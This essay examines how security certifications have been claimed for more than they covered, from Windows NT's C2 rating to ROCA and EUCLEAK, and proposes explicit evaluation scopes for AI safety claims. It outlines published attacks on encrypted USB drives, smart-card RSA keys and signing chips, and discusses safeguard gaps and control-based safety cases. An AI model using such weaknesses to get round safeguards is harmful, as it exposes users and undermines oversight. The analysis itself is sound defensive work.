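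Profiles therefore work well against a vendor who wants to drop a required function or assume away an important threat. They are less effective for the rest of the product. A profile can also have a poor boundary, which every conforming vendor then inherits, but that boundary is public and buyers can press for a better one.

Vendors can also avoid profiles, since EUCC doesn't generally require them. But the highest levels, AVA_VAN 4 and 5, are normally available only for products in an agreed technical field, such as smart cards, or under a listed profile. This keeps vendors from claiming the greatest resistance to attack without an agreed way of testing it. Below those levels, a vendor with a new kind of product may have no suitable profile. Part 1 allows "none" as the product type in such cases, and the buyer then has to judge the vendor's choice of boundary without a common standard.

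## When have security certifications been claimed for more than they covered?

The recorded failures involving security certifications have different causes. In some cases, a buyer or seller treated a valid certificate as covering a part of the product that no laboratory had examined. In others, the certified product was used with settings or in an environment that the certificate didn't cover. A few companies claimed checks that had lapsed or had never happened. Some laboratories examined the right component but missed a serious flaw in it, which is a testing failure rather than an overclaim.

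### Windows NT without a network

In the 1980s and 1990s, the US government rated operating systems under criteria known as the Orange Book. A C2 rating meant, roughly, that the system made each person log in, let people control who could open their files, and kept a record of who did what. According to Microsoft's *Availability of C2 Security Compliant Windows NT*, Windows NT 3.5 with Service Pack 3 had a C2 rating from the National Security Agency by September 1995, and customers who needed that exact version could order it by telephone.

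The rating covered only the base operating system. Networking required a further evaluation under a companion volume, the Red Book, and Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* described that evaluation as still under way for version 3.51. This was a large omission for a product whose server edition existed to share files and printers over a network. Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* explained that the company had left out certain components to save time and reduce the NSA's workload. It also said that these components would have passed, which may be true but which a buyer couldn't check.

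A second limit came from the hardware. In September 1995, GCN, a trade newspaper for government computer buyers, asked about the simple attack of starting a computer from a floppy disk without permission. Its article *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reports one buyer's reply that they looked to the NSA for authority and that the NSA had just certified NT. The NSA said an operating system could not get a C2 rating unless the system and its hardware prevented this attack. The head of Microsoft's C2 team explained that the two Compaq computers used in the evaluation had their floppy drives disabled.

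Most offices in 1995 had computers with working floppy drives, so NT's C2 rating didn't apply to their machines even if they had bought the right version. Buyers seem to have read too much into it, since Microsoft stated in its technical pages that the rating covered the base system and presented NT as a component from which customers could build a C2 system. But even an agency that understood this couldn't buy a rated server for its network.

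In December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale, NT 4.0 received a C2 rating that closed the gap. The rating covered servers and workstations in six roles, both networked and stand-alone. Microsoft announced it in *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999).

### Encrypted USB drives and the module boundary

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. After an accredited laboratory tests a module, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian government jointly validate it. The validation applies inside the module boundary, the line around the module's parts. It gives no assurance about anything outside that boundary, such as a program on the user's computer.

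In December 2009, the German security firm SySS reported that it could open several makers' encrypted USB drives without the password. Some of these drives had validations under FIPS 140-2, the edition then in force, at the second of its four levels. The drives encrypted files with AES, a standard algorithm, using a strong 256-bit key, and SySS did not break the encryption. It attacked the step before that:

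1. The owner plugs in the drive and types a password into a Windows program.
2. The program checks the password.
3. If the password is right, the program sends the drive a string of characters.
4. The drive unlocks its data.

The string in step 3 was the same for every password and every drive of this type. SySS therefore wrote a small tool that changed the running program so that it sent this string whatever password was entered. Schneier's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* quotes an account that describes immediate access to everything on the drive.

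NIST responded that the vulnerability appeared to come from the software authorising decryption, rather than the module it had certified. It added that it was investigating whether to change the certification process, according to Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010). SanDisk also said the flaw was in the application on the host computer, not in the drive's hardware or firmware, as Dark Reading's *Secure USB Flaw Exposed* (2010) reports, and Verbatim made the same distinction. Both issued software updates, while Kingston recalled three ranges of drives.

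The reports disagree about how many of the affected models were validated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* says all of them were. Nextgov lists only the FIPS editions of SanDisk's Cruzer Enterprise and Verbatim's Corporate Secure as certified, and other affected drives from all three makers as uncertified. At least two product lines with "FIPS" in their names were therefore vulnerable, and their buyers had the best reason to feel misled.

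NIST was probably right about where the password check took place, but its answer is a bit too convenient because the drive was also involved in unlocking the data. The drive released its data when it received a string that was the same for every drive of that type, so it could not verify that anyone had typed the right password. A laboratory could find the encryption and key storage sound even though the product failed to do what most people buy it for, which is to keep their files from anyone who finds the drive. If the makers had advertised "validated encryption module; password software not validated", a careful buyer would at least have known what to ask about.

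### Windows 2000 and the benign environment

On October 29, 2002, Microsoft (2002) announced a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 at EAL4, the fourth of seven assurance levels. It described the certificate as covering the broadest set of real-world scenarios that any operating system had yet achieved. The claim had some basis, because the evaluation included networked as well as single machines, with shared accounts, encrypted files and encrypted connections between computers. It therefore avoided the main weakness of the 1995 rating.

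Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) defines the exact scope of the evaluation as three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one particular hotfix, on eight models of Compaq and Dell computer. It excludes email services, web-based applications, firewall functions and the service for issuing digital certificates. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) lists Terminal Services, which lets people work on a server from another computer, as also unevaluated.

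The assumptions limited the certification more than the exclusions did. Microsoft assumed that every other system communicating with Windows 2000 was under the same management and security rules. It also assumed that administrators were neither careless nor hostile, and that authorised users would cooperate in a benign environment. The US certification body, the National Information Assurance Partnership, accepted these assumptions with a slight difference. Its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) also places the system in a "relatively benign environment", but warns that users may try to get round the security controls.

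Jonathan Shapiro, an operating system security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote the best-known critique of the certificate, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. It makes two separate arguments.

Shapiro's first argument is that the requirements were weak. Microsoft had claimed conformance to the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the NSA had written for a non-hostile and well-managed group of users. The profile covers casual or accidental attempts to breach security and explicitly excludes determined, well-funded attackers. Shapiro therefore advised buyers not to connect the computer to the internet, run email, or install software from anyone they didn't trust completely. A higher assurance level would only make people surer that the system met weak requirements. He conceded that the profile was the most complete one then standardised for operating systems and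 that commercial Unix systems were no better.

He also argued, as his second point, that EAL4 involved a lot of paperwork and almost no inspection of the software. He compared it to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers.

Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, defends the evaluation. He quotes the evaluation methodology to show that EAL4 required evaluators to examine a subset of the source code, of a size they judged appropriate, and to run their own tests and vulnerability analysis. He also argues that critics should read the security target instead of judging by the profile or the level. He writes that nobody had said the profile was enough for a machine on the internet, and that he hopes Microsoft had not said so either.

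Jarvis is right about the code, but this supports the case for Windows 2000 less than it might seem. By his own account, the vulnerability analysis at EAL4 covered resistance to attackers with low attack potential. The security target also strengthens Shapiro's first argument. Microsoft went beyond the profile by adding protection for network traffic and encrypted files, to which Shapiro gives only three words, but it kept the assumption that the whole network was under one management.

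Microsoft's publicity had its own problems. The table compares four statements about the certificate with the records.

| Statement | What the records support |
|---|---|
| Microsoft: the laboratory conducts "exhaustive testing at the source-code level" | EAL4 required a look at part of the code; Microsoft's own security tests concentrated on the system's interfaces |
| Microsoft: the "highest level" of certification | Level 4 of 7, which Sun's Solaris already had; countries generally recognised one another's certificates only up to level 4 |
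| Shapiro: evaluators inspect essentially none of the code | They had to inspect a sample |
| Shapiro: keep the system off the internet | The profile and the assumption about a single management both support this |

The second statement comes from an interview that Microsoft (2002) published the same day. Its wording is ambiguous and may mean the highest level for that breadth of scenarios, which would be easier to defend.

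The press release omitted the assumptions. A reader told that the certificate covered real-world deployment scenarios would hardly have guessed that they included no hostile network. The certificate itself wasn't false, because the level was accurate and the security target was public, but the press release overclaimed by calling "benign" scenarios "real-world".

In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in a Windows service that lets programs on different computers call one another. The flaw affected Windows 2000 as well as Windows XP, and the Windows 2000 security target lists support for such calls among the components the evaluation covered. The evaluators had missed a flaw in code they were responsible for, but the attack came over networks that the security target assumed the system would not be connected to. An organisation that met every assumption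 would have been hard to infect from outside, though an employee could still have brought the worm in by plugging in an infected laptop. The evaluated configuration also predated the patch. Whether an infection counts as a missed flaw or as use outside the certified conditions therefore depends on whether the customer met those conditions.

The certificate stood despite the criticism. Redmond Channel Partner fairly summarized it as meaning that Windows 2000 was "securable" if administrators followed Microsoft's configuration guides, but not secure out of the box.

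### Taiwan's citizen cards

Taiwanese citizens use a government smart card to file taxes and register cars online. The card creates an RSA key for its owner, and the key is safe only if nobody can guess the two large prime numbers used to make it. Bernstein, Chang and colleagues downloaded more than two million 1024-bit public keys from the government's directory and recovered the secret keys for 184 of them (*Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, 2013).

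The first 103 were easy. Suppose two cards happen to use the same prime *p*, so that their public numbers are

N₁ = p × q₁ and N₂ = p × q₂

A computer can almost instantly find the greatest common divisor of N₁ and N₂, which is *p*, and dividing each by *p* gives the other two primes. The whole search took 45 minutes on four processor cores, using a method that checks millions of keys at once. Properly random primes of this size would never coincide, but one prime appeared in 46 keys. It was the first prime after 2⁵¹¹ + 2⁵¹⁰, which is roughly what a card would produce if its random-number generator returned only zeros and the software then set the top two bits.

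Other primes consisted of short repeating patterns. The researchers guessed further patterns, allowed for scattered errors, and broke another 81 keys, none of which shared a prime with any other key.

The chip, made by Renesas, had a German Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+, and the finished card, from Chunghwa Telecom, had a FIPS 140-2 validation at Level 2. The ministry's certificate authority, MOICA, called the cards "high security" and cited accreditation under the older FIPS 140-1, also at Level 2.

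Each certificate came with a condition. The FIPS validation applied only when the card was in "FIPS mode", in which its software checked the random-number generator for obvious failures and scrambled the output before using it. In the other mode, the software did neither. The German certification report required the card's software developer to add that scrambling step, but the chip kept its certificate whether or not the developer did so.

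MOICA estimated that about 10,000 cards were issued without the tests. *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, the researchers' own SmartFacts website, attributes this to what MOICA called human error. MOICA's description was therefore an overclaim for those cards, even though the cards themselves were the certified model. Their owners had no practical way to tell which mode their card was in.

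Using the wrong mode explains only part of the failure. The generator was inside the certified chip, and neither certification caught its faults. FIPS mode might not have caught all of them either. One test that the standard required compares each 16-bit block of output with the block before it. This test immediately catches a generator stuck on zeros, but it can miss one stuck on 001001001…, because 16 isn't a multiple of three and so consecutive blocks differ. The scrambling step would have made such keys harder to attack without making them properly random. Bernstein and colleagues therefore treat the episode as a failure of certified hardware and software, not only as a case of cards used in the wrong mode.

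MOICA first responded in 2012 by revoking only the certificates that shared a prime and replacing those users' cards. That left 81 breakable keys, plus thousands of others from a batch made with an untrustworthy generator. After a second report in June 2013, MOICA revoked the rest of the compromised certificates and began contacting 408 registration offices to trace every card in the batch. The 184 broken keys are less than 2% of the 10,000 cards, so looking for visibly bad keys would not have found most of the cards that needed replacing.

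### Checks that lapsed or never happened

The certificates so far were genuine. In two US cases, the companies that did the certifying misdescribed their own checks.

ControlScan sold seals that online shops displayed to show customers that it had checked the shops' privacy and security. In February 2010, the FTC alleged that ControlScan had done little or nothing to verify some of these shops' privacy protection. The seals carried the current date, which suggested a review that day, but ControlScan reviewed some sites weekly and others not at all after the first check. The company settled for $750,000, a judgment the FTC suspended because it couldn't pay, and its founder gave up $102,000.

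TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, promised to recheck its clients every year. The FTC alleged in November 2014 that it had skipped these checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It had also let clients keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. Many of its seals were presumably deserved when first granted, and some of the sites it failed to recheck would have passed again, but the sites' customers were relying on a review that was older than TRUSTe had told them.

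A company can still break a precise promise, but the breach is easier to prove. TRUSTe promised annual reviews, so investigators could count the ones it missed. A promise of "regular" reviews would have left room for argument.

A more serious accusation concerns FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving the security of cloud services. In December 2025, federal prosecutors charged a former product manager at a government contractor with fraud and obstructing audits. They allege that the manager falsely claimed a cloud platform had the security controls required for FedRAMP and military use, hid the shortcomings from outside assessors, and misled the US Army into sponsoring the platform for approval. An indictment doesn't establish that these allegations are true. If they are, the deceit was in the evidence behind the approval, and its written scope could still have been perfectly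 accurate.

### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Two flaws in security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon are the clearest examples of the opposite problem. The certificates covered the vulnerable function in the vulnerable product, but the evaluators missed the weakness.

ROCA, which a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed in 2017, was another failure in making RSA keys. Infineon's software built each prime in the form

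p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where *M* is a fixed product of small primes, and only *k* and *a* change from key to key. This made key generation faster, but it left far fewer possible primes than an attacker should face. Someone with nothing but the public key could recognise a vulnerable key and then work out the private one. The researchers put the worst case for a 2048-bit key at about 140 years of computing on one processor core, or some 51 days on a thousand. Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

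The Taiwanese keys had failed because a generator malfunctioned on cards in the wrong mode. In this case, Infineon's software worked as designed, on chips with the right version and settings.

EUCLEAK came from Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab in 2024 and affects ECDSA, a common method of making digital signatures. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k* and computes

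s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod n

where *d* is the private key and an observer can know *s*, *h*, *r* and *n*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can therefore solve for *d*. On Infineon's chips, the time needed to compute k⁻¹ varied with *k*, and Roche recovered it by measuring the chip's electromagnetic signals. An attacker needs to get hold of the device, open it, and use equipment costing about €11,000. The best-known affected product is the YubiKey 5, a small key for logging in to accounts. Newer YubiKeys use different software, but owners can't update the old ones.

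By Roche's count, the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability analysis. Evaluators at those levels are supposed to look for this kind of laboratory attack, so the makers couldn't argue that the attacker was stronger than the certificate covered.

A more exact scope statement wouldn't have protected anyone from either flaw. A government could have bought the evaluated chip, followed all the guidance, met every assumption and still issued breakable identity cards. The remedy was better tests or more outside scrutiny of the design. Exact version numbers did matter afterwards, when customers had to identify which of their products contained the faulty code.

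### What thousands of certificates show

Single cases don't show how common this is. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, tried to get an overview by collecting every record on the Common Criteria portal, a total of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, with more than 10,000 accompanying documents. Evaluations can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so vendors have a reason to keep the evaluated part of a product small.

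Their software extracts names, versions and requirements from the documents and compares each certified product with a US government database of known vulnerabilities. It accepts a match only if the vendor is the same, the version numbers agree and the product names are similar enough. The team tuned the similarity threshold until nearly 90% of matches were correct in samples that experts checked. A stricter threshold would have removed some errors but missed more real matches.

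The results confirm that serious flaws, such as ROCA, turn up in products with high assurance levels. They also show that products meeting certain security requirements tend to have fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. The requirements may reduce vulnerabilities, or more careful vendors may choose them.

The matching method identifies certified products by title, and the title often covers more than the laboratory evaluated. A flaw in the Windows 2000 email service could count against the Windows 2000 certificate, although email was outside the evaluation. A raw count of vulnerabilities in certified products therefore mixes flaws that evaluators missed with flaws in parts they never examined. To separate them, someone would have to compare each vulnerability report with the product's security target. The collection also leaves out sales brochures and purchasing decisions, where most overclaims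 happen.

A follow-up study, *Chain of trust* (2024), traces how certificates refer to one another, for example when a smart card builds on a chip that has its own certificate. Almost all of these references marked a real dependency, so they help identify which products a flaw like ROCA might affect. Indirect references are less reliable for this, because a card may not use the faulty function of a chip several layers down. The study also notes that vendors may leave a function out of the certified claims even when it is central to that type of product. The USB drives had much the same problem under a different certification scheme.

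### Which failures a clear scope statement would have prevented

| Case | Where the failure was | Would a clear, prominent scope statement have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows NT, 1995 | Networking and floppy drives outside the rating | Probably, for buyers who had a choice of product |
| USB drives, 2010 | Password program outside the validated module | The false confidence, yes; the flaw, no |
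| Windows 2000, 2002 | Assumption of a friendly network | Partly; few buyers could have met the condition |
| Taiwan's cards | Wrong mode and a bad random-number generator | Perhaps the wrong mode; not the generator |
| ControlScan and TRUSTe | Reviews late or missing | No |
| FedRAMP charges, 2025 | Alleged deception of assessors | No |
| ROCA and EUCLEAK | Flaws that evaluators missed | No |

The "yes" answers depend on someone reading the statement while they can still act on it. An agency choosing a server in 1995 could have asked for a network evaluation or put the machine in a locked room. Someone who learned only after buying an encrypted drive that the password program was outside the module could do little except perhaps stop carrying payroll files on it.

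Windows 2000 is the hardest case to judge. The conditions of its certification were in a public document of more than a hundred pages, but Microsoft could have said in one line of its press release that the evaluation assumed a network under one management with no untrusted connections. Many customers would still have connected their machines to the internet, because they needed email and all the commercial alternatives had similar limits, but they would at least have known that the certificate was no reason to spend less on firewalls.

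In Taiwan, the certificate was already explicitly limited to FIPS mode, but the staff preparing the cards failed to follow that condition about 10,000 times. Bernstein and colleagues want certifiers to prohibit such error-prone options instead of just excluding them from the certificate. A card that can't leave its certified mode protects citizens, who never see the paperwork, much better than a limit written on the certificate.

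## Can the target-of-evaluation method be applied to AI services?

AI developers could copy one part of Common Criteria without setting up any laboratories, namely its rule that the vendor must write down exactly which product a test covers. The argument for copying it has three premises:

1. How safely an AI product behaves depends on the deployment path.
2. People who read a safety claim often can't tell which path it describes.
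3. If the developer names the exact object it tested, readers can compare that object with the one they use.

So developers should attach a target of evaluation to each public safety claim.

The evidence that safety depends on the deployment path is good but uneven. Fable 5.1 handled long conversations about self-harm much better in claude.ai than through the API, but it did no better in claude.ai on elections. Leaving the path unstated is more of a problem in headlines and sales pages than in system cards. The claim that naming the object evaluated corrects this problem is the weakest of the three, because it assumes that the developer can name the object, that the object stays the same for a while, and that somebody looks it up. Naming the object also does not address flaws that testers miss, such as ROCA.

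Most objections apply more strongly to the full Common Criteria process, which can take years, than to its way of describing a product, which might need only a page from the developer.

### From a firewall to a chatbot

Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) gives a whole local network, with its terminals and servers, as an example of a target of evaluation (TOE), so a chat service isn't too complicated to be one in principle. Some elements match better than others.

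| Common Criteria element | AI counterpart | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| TOE | A model and its safeguards on a named surface and endpoint | Well, if one company runs all of it |
| TOE reference | Model version, plus versions of the prompt and filters | Partly; filters often have no public version number |
| Security target | The scope section of a system card | Well, but no independent body has to check it |
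| Operational environment | The customer's prompt, tools and account checks | Well |
| Evaluated configuration | Reasoning setting, system prompt, filter thresholds | Well, if the developer discloses them |
| Functional requirement | "Refuses requests of this kind" | Poorly |
| Assurance level | Effort and skill of the people attacking the system | Partly; there is no common scale |
| Protection profile | Shared requirements for one type of AI product | No official one to copy |
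| Assurance continuity | New tests after each update | Poorly |

The mismatch over functional requirements is the most serious. A firewall fails its requirement if an evaluator finds one packet that it lets through against its rules. By that standard, every Claude model in Anthropic's paired tests would fail, even in claude.ai. A requirement for a chatbot has to be a rate on a named set of requests, and someone has to decide what rate is good enough.

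### Services that change without notice

The company behind a chatbot can replace the model, prompt or filter for everyone overnight, whereas a firewall stays at version 4.1 until its owner installs 4.2. Patel (2026), a former evaluator, explains why this makes certification difficult in *SoK*, a review of how Common Criteria evaluations go wrong. An evaluation takes months, and by the time the certificate is issued, the vendor has already replaced the software it covers. Customers of a hosted service also have no copy of their own to configure as it was tested. Patel discusses certifying the process that produces each version, or certifying a small stable core and letting the rest change, but no scheme has a workable form of either.

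Hosting makes other things easier, though. The company knows exactly what it is running, and much of its safety testing is automatic, so it can repeat the tests after a change. The number of prompts it needs depends on how small a change it wants to notice. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the failure rates before and after an update, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level takes roughly

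n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent prompts for each version. For a rise from 0.5% to 1%, that is about 4,700, which is a lot of work for human graders but not for an automated test.

To deal with changing settings, Patel prefers a command that checks whether a device is in its evaluated configuration. An AI service could similarly return a configuration number with every reply, covering the model, the developer's prompt and the filters. A customer's software could then raise an alarm when the number no longer matched the one in the safety claim. Azure already takes a small step toward this by giving notice when a filter didn't run.

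Certifiers also look at how vendors manage changes. Staaf (2026), in *Combitech EUCC Services*, recommends a separate ISO specification, TS 9569, as a source of patch management requirements.

Auditors can also assess a hosted AI service. MindSpore, Huawei's AI framework project, says its tools helped Huawei Cloud's text-recognition service pass AIC4, a German catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services. One of the service's models had been 66% accurate under attack. Huawei then added techniques that identify manipulated images with over 95% accuracy. The second figure measures detection of manipulated images, so a customer still doesn't know how accurately the improved service reads text under attack.

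### Random answers and unlisted harms

A language model may refuse a request one day and answer it the next, even with the same settings. ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), a summary of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference, says this conflicts with Common Criteria's basic principle that a given input should produce a predictable, repeatable output.

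Common Criteria already covers random-number generators, whose output is supposed to be unpredictable, so evaluators can't judge one by whether it gives the right number. As Patel describes, the vendor has to document where the randomness physically comes from, include tests for malfunctions, and estimate from raw samples how unpredictable the output is. A required refusal rate likewise applies to many outputs together. The comparison is limited, because engineers know what ideal random output looks like, but nobody has a complete description of ideal answers from a chatbot.

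The harder objection is that a learned model has no list of specified behaviors for an evaluator to test. Patel points out that a security claim is typically such a list, for example the encryption methods a device accepts, and that the evaluator can try each entry. People discover a learned model's failures instead of specifying them in advance, and Patel doesn't know what a functional requirement for a classifier should assert.

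A developer can partly avoid this problem by making a narrower claim. An outsider could check "refuses 99% of the requests in this test set, which covers 16 policy areas", but not "safe". The narrower claim doesn't cover kinds of misuse that nobody thought to include in the test set. A Common Criteria certificate has the same limit, but a certified product such as a firewall has a few defined jobs, while people ask chatbots about almost any subject. A claim about a chatbot is therefore likely to leave much more uncovered.

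The conference speakers propose eventually adding packages of requirements for probabilistic outputs to protection profiles. For now, they suggest treating the language model as a component that the product doesn't rely on for security, and surrounding it with predictable "mediator" components that a laboratory can evaluate at EAL2, a low assurance level.

In the shop whose agent handles refunds, a mediator could be an ordinary program that allows refunds only to the original card and up to £50. A laboratory could test this program thoroughly, regardless of what the model writes. The shop would then have a firm limit on what the agent can do with money, but no assurance about what it says to customers. This kind of mediator wouldn't help the budgeting app whose user asks about painkillers, because the harm would come from what the model says.

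### Parts that belong to different companies

A bank's chatbot may combine one company's model, another's cloud and filter, and the bank's own prompt and tools. Each supplier could publish an accurate safety claim that assumes somebody else checks the tool results, even if nobody does. Patel describes the same problem in security targets. A vendor may reasonably exclude each function it leaves to the environment, but enough exclusions leave the laboratory with little to evaluate.

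Somebody therefore has to test the assembled system, and usually only the bank can. Suppliers' scope statements would at least show the bank what it still has to test. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, a Singapore AI Safety Institute post that UK AISI recommends, discusses how to build realistic tests of whole systems. At least one AI assessment method also normally covers whole systems. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) explains that the assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, requires a well-defined object of assessment in which the AI is part of a larger system.

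A three-person company may not be able to afford such tests. It can still say truthfully that its supplier tested the model and that nobody has tested the app.

### Certified products with "AI" in the name

Vendors who define their own target of evaluation can choose one that is trivially easy to secure. Narrowing the target in this way is an old problem in Common Criteria, and it already occurs in products sold as AI.

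In March 2025, the Swedish security company Clavister announced an EAL4+ certificate for its latest "AI-powered" software. Clavister (2025) clarified in June that the AI functions weren't part of the security target, so the certificate, though genuine, covered only the rest of the product.

MindSpore announced an earlier certificate, at EAL2+, under a headline calling its software the world's first trustworthy AI framework to be certified. According to *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024), the later EAL4+ evaluation tested functions that generate images designed to fool a computer-vision model and functions that harden models against such images. It did not cover building applications that use MindSpore to train or run models, although training and running models are the main reasons to use an AI framework.

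A certificate can also specify a product exactly and still be poor evidence about any AI features it has. *Oracle AI Database 26ai* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, specifies version 23.26.0 with the October 2025 security patches, running on Oracle Linux 8, but it classes the product as a relational database and uses a protection profile for databases.

These cases confirm that vendors will choose convenient objects to evaluate, but they also show why vendors should have to write the object down. The exclusions for MindSpore are in the executive summary of a 12-page report, where a buyer can find them in minutes, whereas the phrase "trustworthy AI" alone gives a buyer nothing to check. Letting buyers define the object, as protection profiles do, is a better safeguard. Hospitals, for instance, could agree that any claim about a patient chatbot must cover long conversations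 and the languages their patients speak.

### Buyers who don't read and attackers who do

Patel thinks buyers rarely check whether a certificate excludes the parts they depend on, and doubts that purchasing departments would read a more detailed one. Patel's evidence is qualitative and the first-hand part comes from one laboratory, but the failures in the previous section give little reason to disagree. A scope statement can still be useful without every buyer reading it, because one journalist, competitor or regulator who compares a slogan with the stated object of evaluation can force a correction, and software can compare configuration numbers automatically.

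Disclosing gaps in a safeguard's coverage could help attackers, who may read the disclosures more carefully than buyers do. For example, a notice that a biology filter doesn't run on a certain endpoint could help someone who wants to make a pathogen. Keeping most gaps secret does little good, because an attacker can send the same request to every endpoint and see which one answers. AWS and OpenAI already document several of their gaps. For rare and very severe harms, though, saving an attacker even a little time might matter.

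A developer can reduce this risk by listing only the paths its claim covers. A path might be missing because it is unprotected or because nobody tested it, so an omission reveals less than naming the unprotected paths would. Auditors can see the full list in confidence. Common Criteria similarly makes the security target public but not the laboratory's technical report. If a gap is too dangerous to disclose even by omission, the developer should close it before making any general claim about the product.

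### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three types of argument that developers of advanced AI typically use. These arguments differ in how well they carry over from one deployment path to another.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | Paths it can cover |
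|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model lacks the dangerous capability | Potentially all, if the tests drew out everything the model can do |
| Control | Safeguards prevent harm even if the model is capable of it | Those with the same safeguards |
| Alignment | The model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions | Probably many, but prompts, tools or further training may change its behaviour |

A developer that relies on control arguments would therefore need to name its deployment paths most carefully. A safety case is more demanding than a security target in one respect. Common Criteria takes the vendor's list of threats as given, whereas a safety case has to justify why the remaining risk is acceptable.

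A safety case needs a definition of "acceptable" risk, which developers have mostly not supplied. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Some frameworks have changed since. Without a risk threshold, a safety case could describe the system it covers perfectly and readers still couldn't tell whether its argument had succeeded.

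### Driverless cars on city streets and freeways

Makers of driverless cars limit their claims with an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. It may specify areas, types of road, speeds and weather.

Waymo's service in November 2026 shows how this works. The company had allowed its cars on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 11, after cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order applied only to California. The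 restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

City rides continued. A company's low overall crash rate could be accurate and still be weak evidence of how safely its cars drive in freeway construction zones, which probably account for very few of its miles.

Because the domain separated freeways from streets, the regulator could withdraw permission for one and keep it for the other. An AI company could similarly withdraw a claim for one endpoint without withdrawing the product. But freeways were inside Waymo's permitted domain when the incidents happened, so naming the conditions hadn't made them safe. A driverless car can usually detect that it is approaching a freeway and take another route, whereas a model behind an API may be unable to detect that an app maker sells it as a counsellor.

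### Proofs with published limits

seL4 is a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system) with mathematical proofs that its code behaves as specified. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists exactly where the proofs apply, and the table gives four of its entries. The "fast path" is a shortcut in the code for the most common messages between programs.

| Configuration | Code matches its specification | Access control and confidentiality |
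|---|---|---|
| Armv7, Sabre Lite board | Proved | Proved |
| Armv7, IMX8MM board | Proved | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved, except the fast path | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | In progress | Not listed |

The page also lists features that no verified configuration covers, including the kernel's start-up. An AI developer could similarly publish a table with deployment paths as rows and safety properties as columns, leaving untested cells empty.

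People can still read too much into even such a precise list. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who has downloaded seL4 doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel, and that a system built on a verified kernel isn't automatically verified. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the original proof, adds in *The Proof* that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

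A recent project stated its limits in a similar way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, which are small test programs that feed data into a library. The proofs apply to inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those bounds, no input can crash these test programs, which is a much stronger guarantee than passing a million tests.

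Calling the 123 libraries "proven safe" would be an overclaim. An application may use a library in ways that the test programs don't, and most computers have a different kind of processor. This approach also needs an exact specification, which exists for "doesn't crash" but not for "gives no harmful advice", so it would suit the refund limit in the shop's mediator much better than the model's conversation.

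### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

The certificates that AI companies advertise most often cover an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI, rather than a particular AI service. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets the requirements for these management systems. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) stresses that the standard isn't a technical specification for individual AI systems, and that certification doesn't automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act.

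Anthropic accurately describes its certificate as one for "our AI management system". The certificate is evidence that an auditor found an organised process for managing risk, which a careful buyer should want, but it isn't evidence of how any model behaves. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, failures on harmful requests through the bare API became more common, and nothing in the certificate would have had to change. A company with excellent procedures may knowingly release a model that does worse on one test, for example because it judges the failures to be mild.

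The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance, introduced AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. Certification involves auditing a business's controls and running technical tests on its agent. The certificate therefore covers that agent, with the prompts and tools around it, rather than the underlying model. If a voice company gets a certificate for its customer-service agent, another company can't rely on it for a different agent that uses the same model. Buyers also need to know which version of the agent the testers attacked and what they tried, since the name of the standard covers both the audit and the tests.

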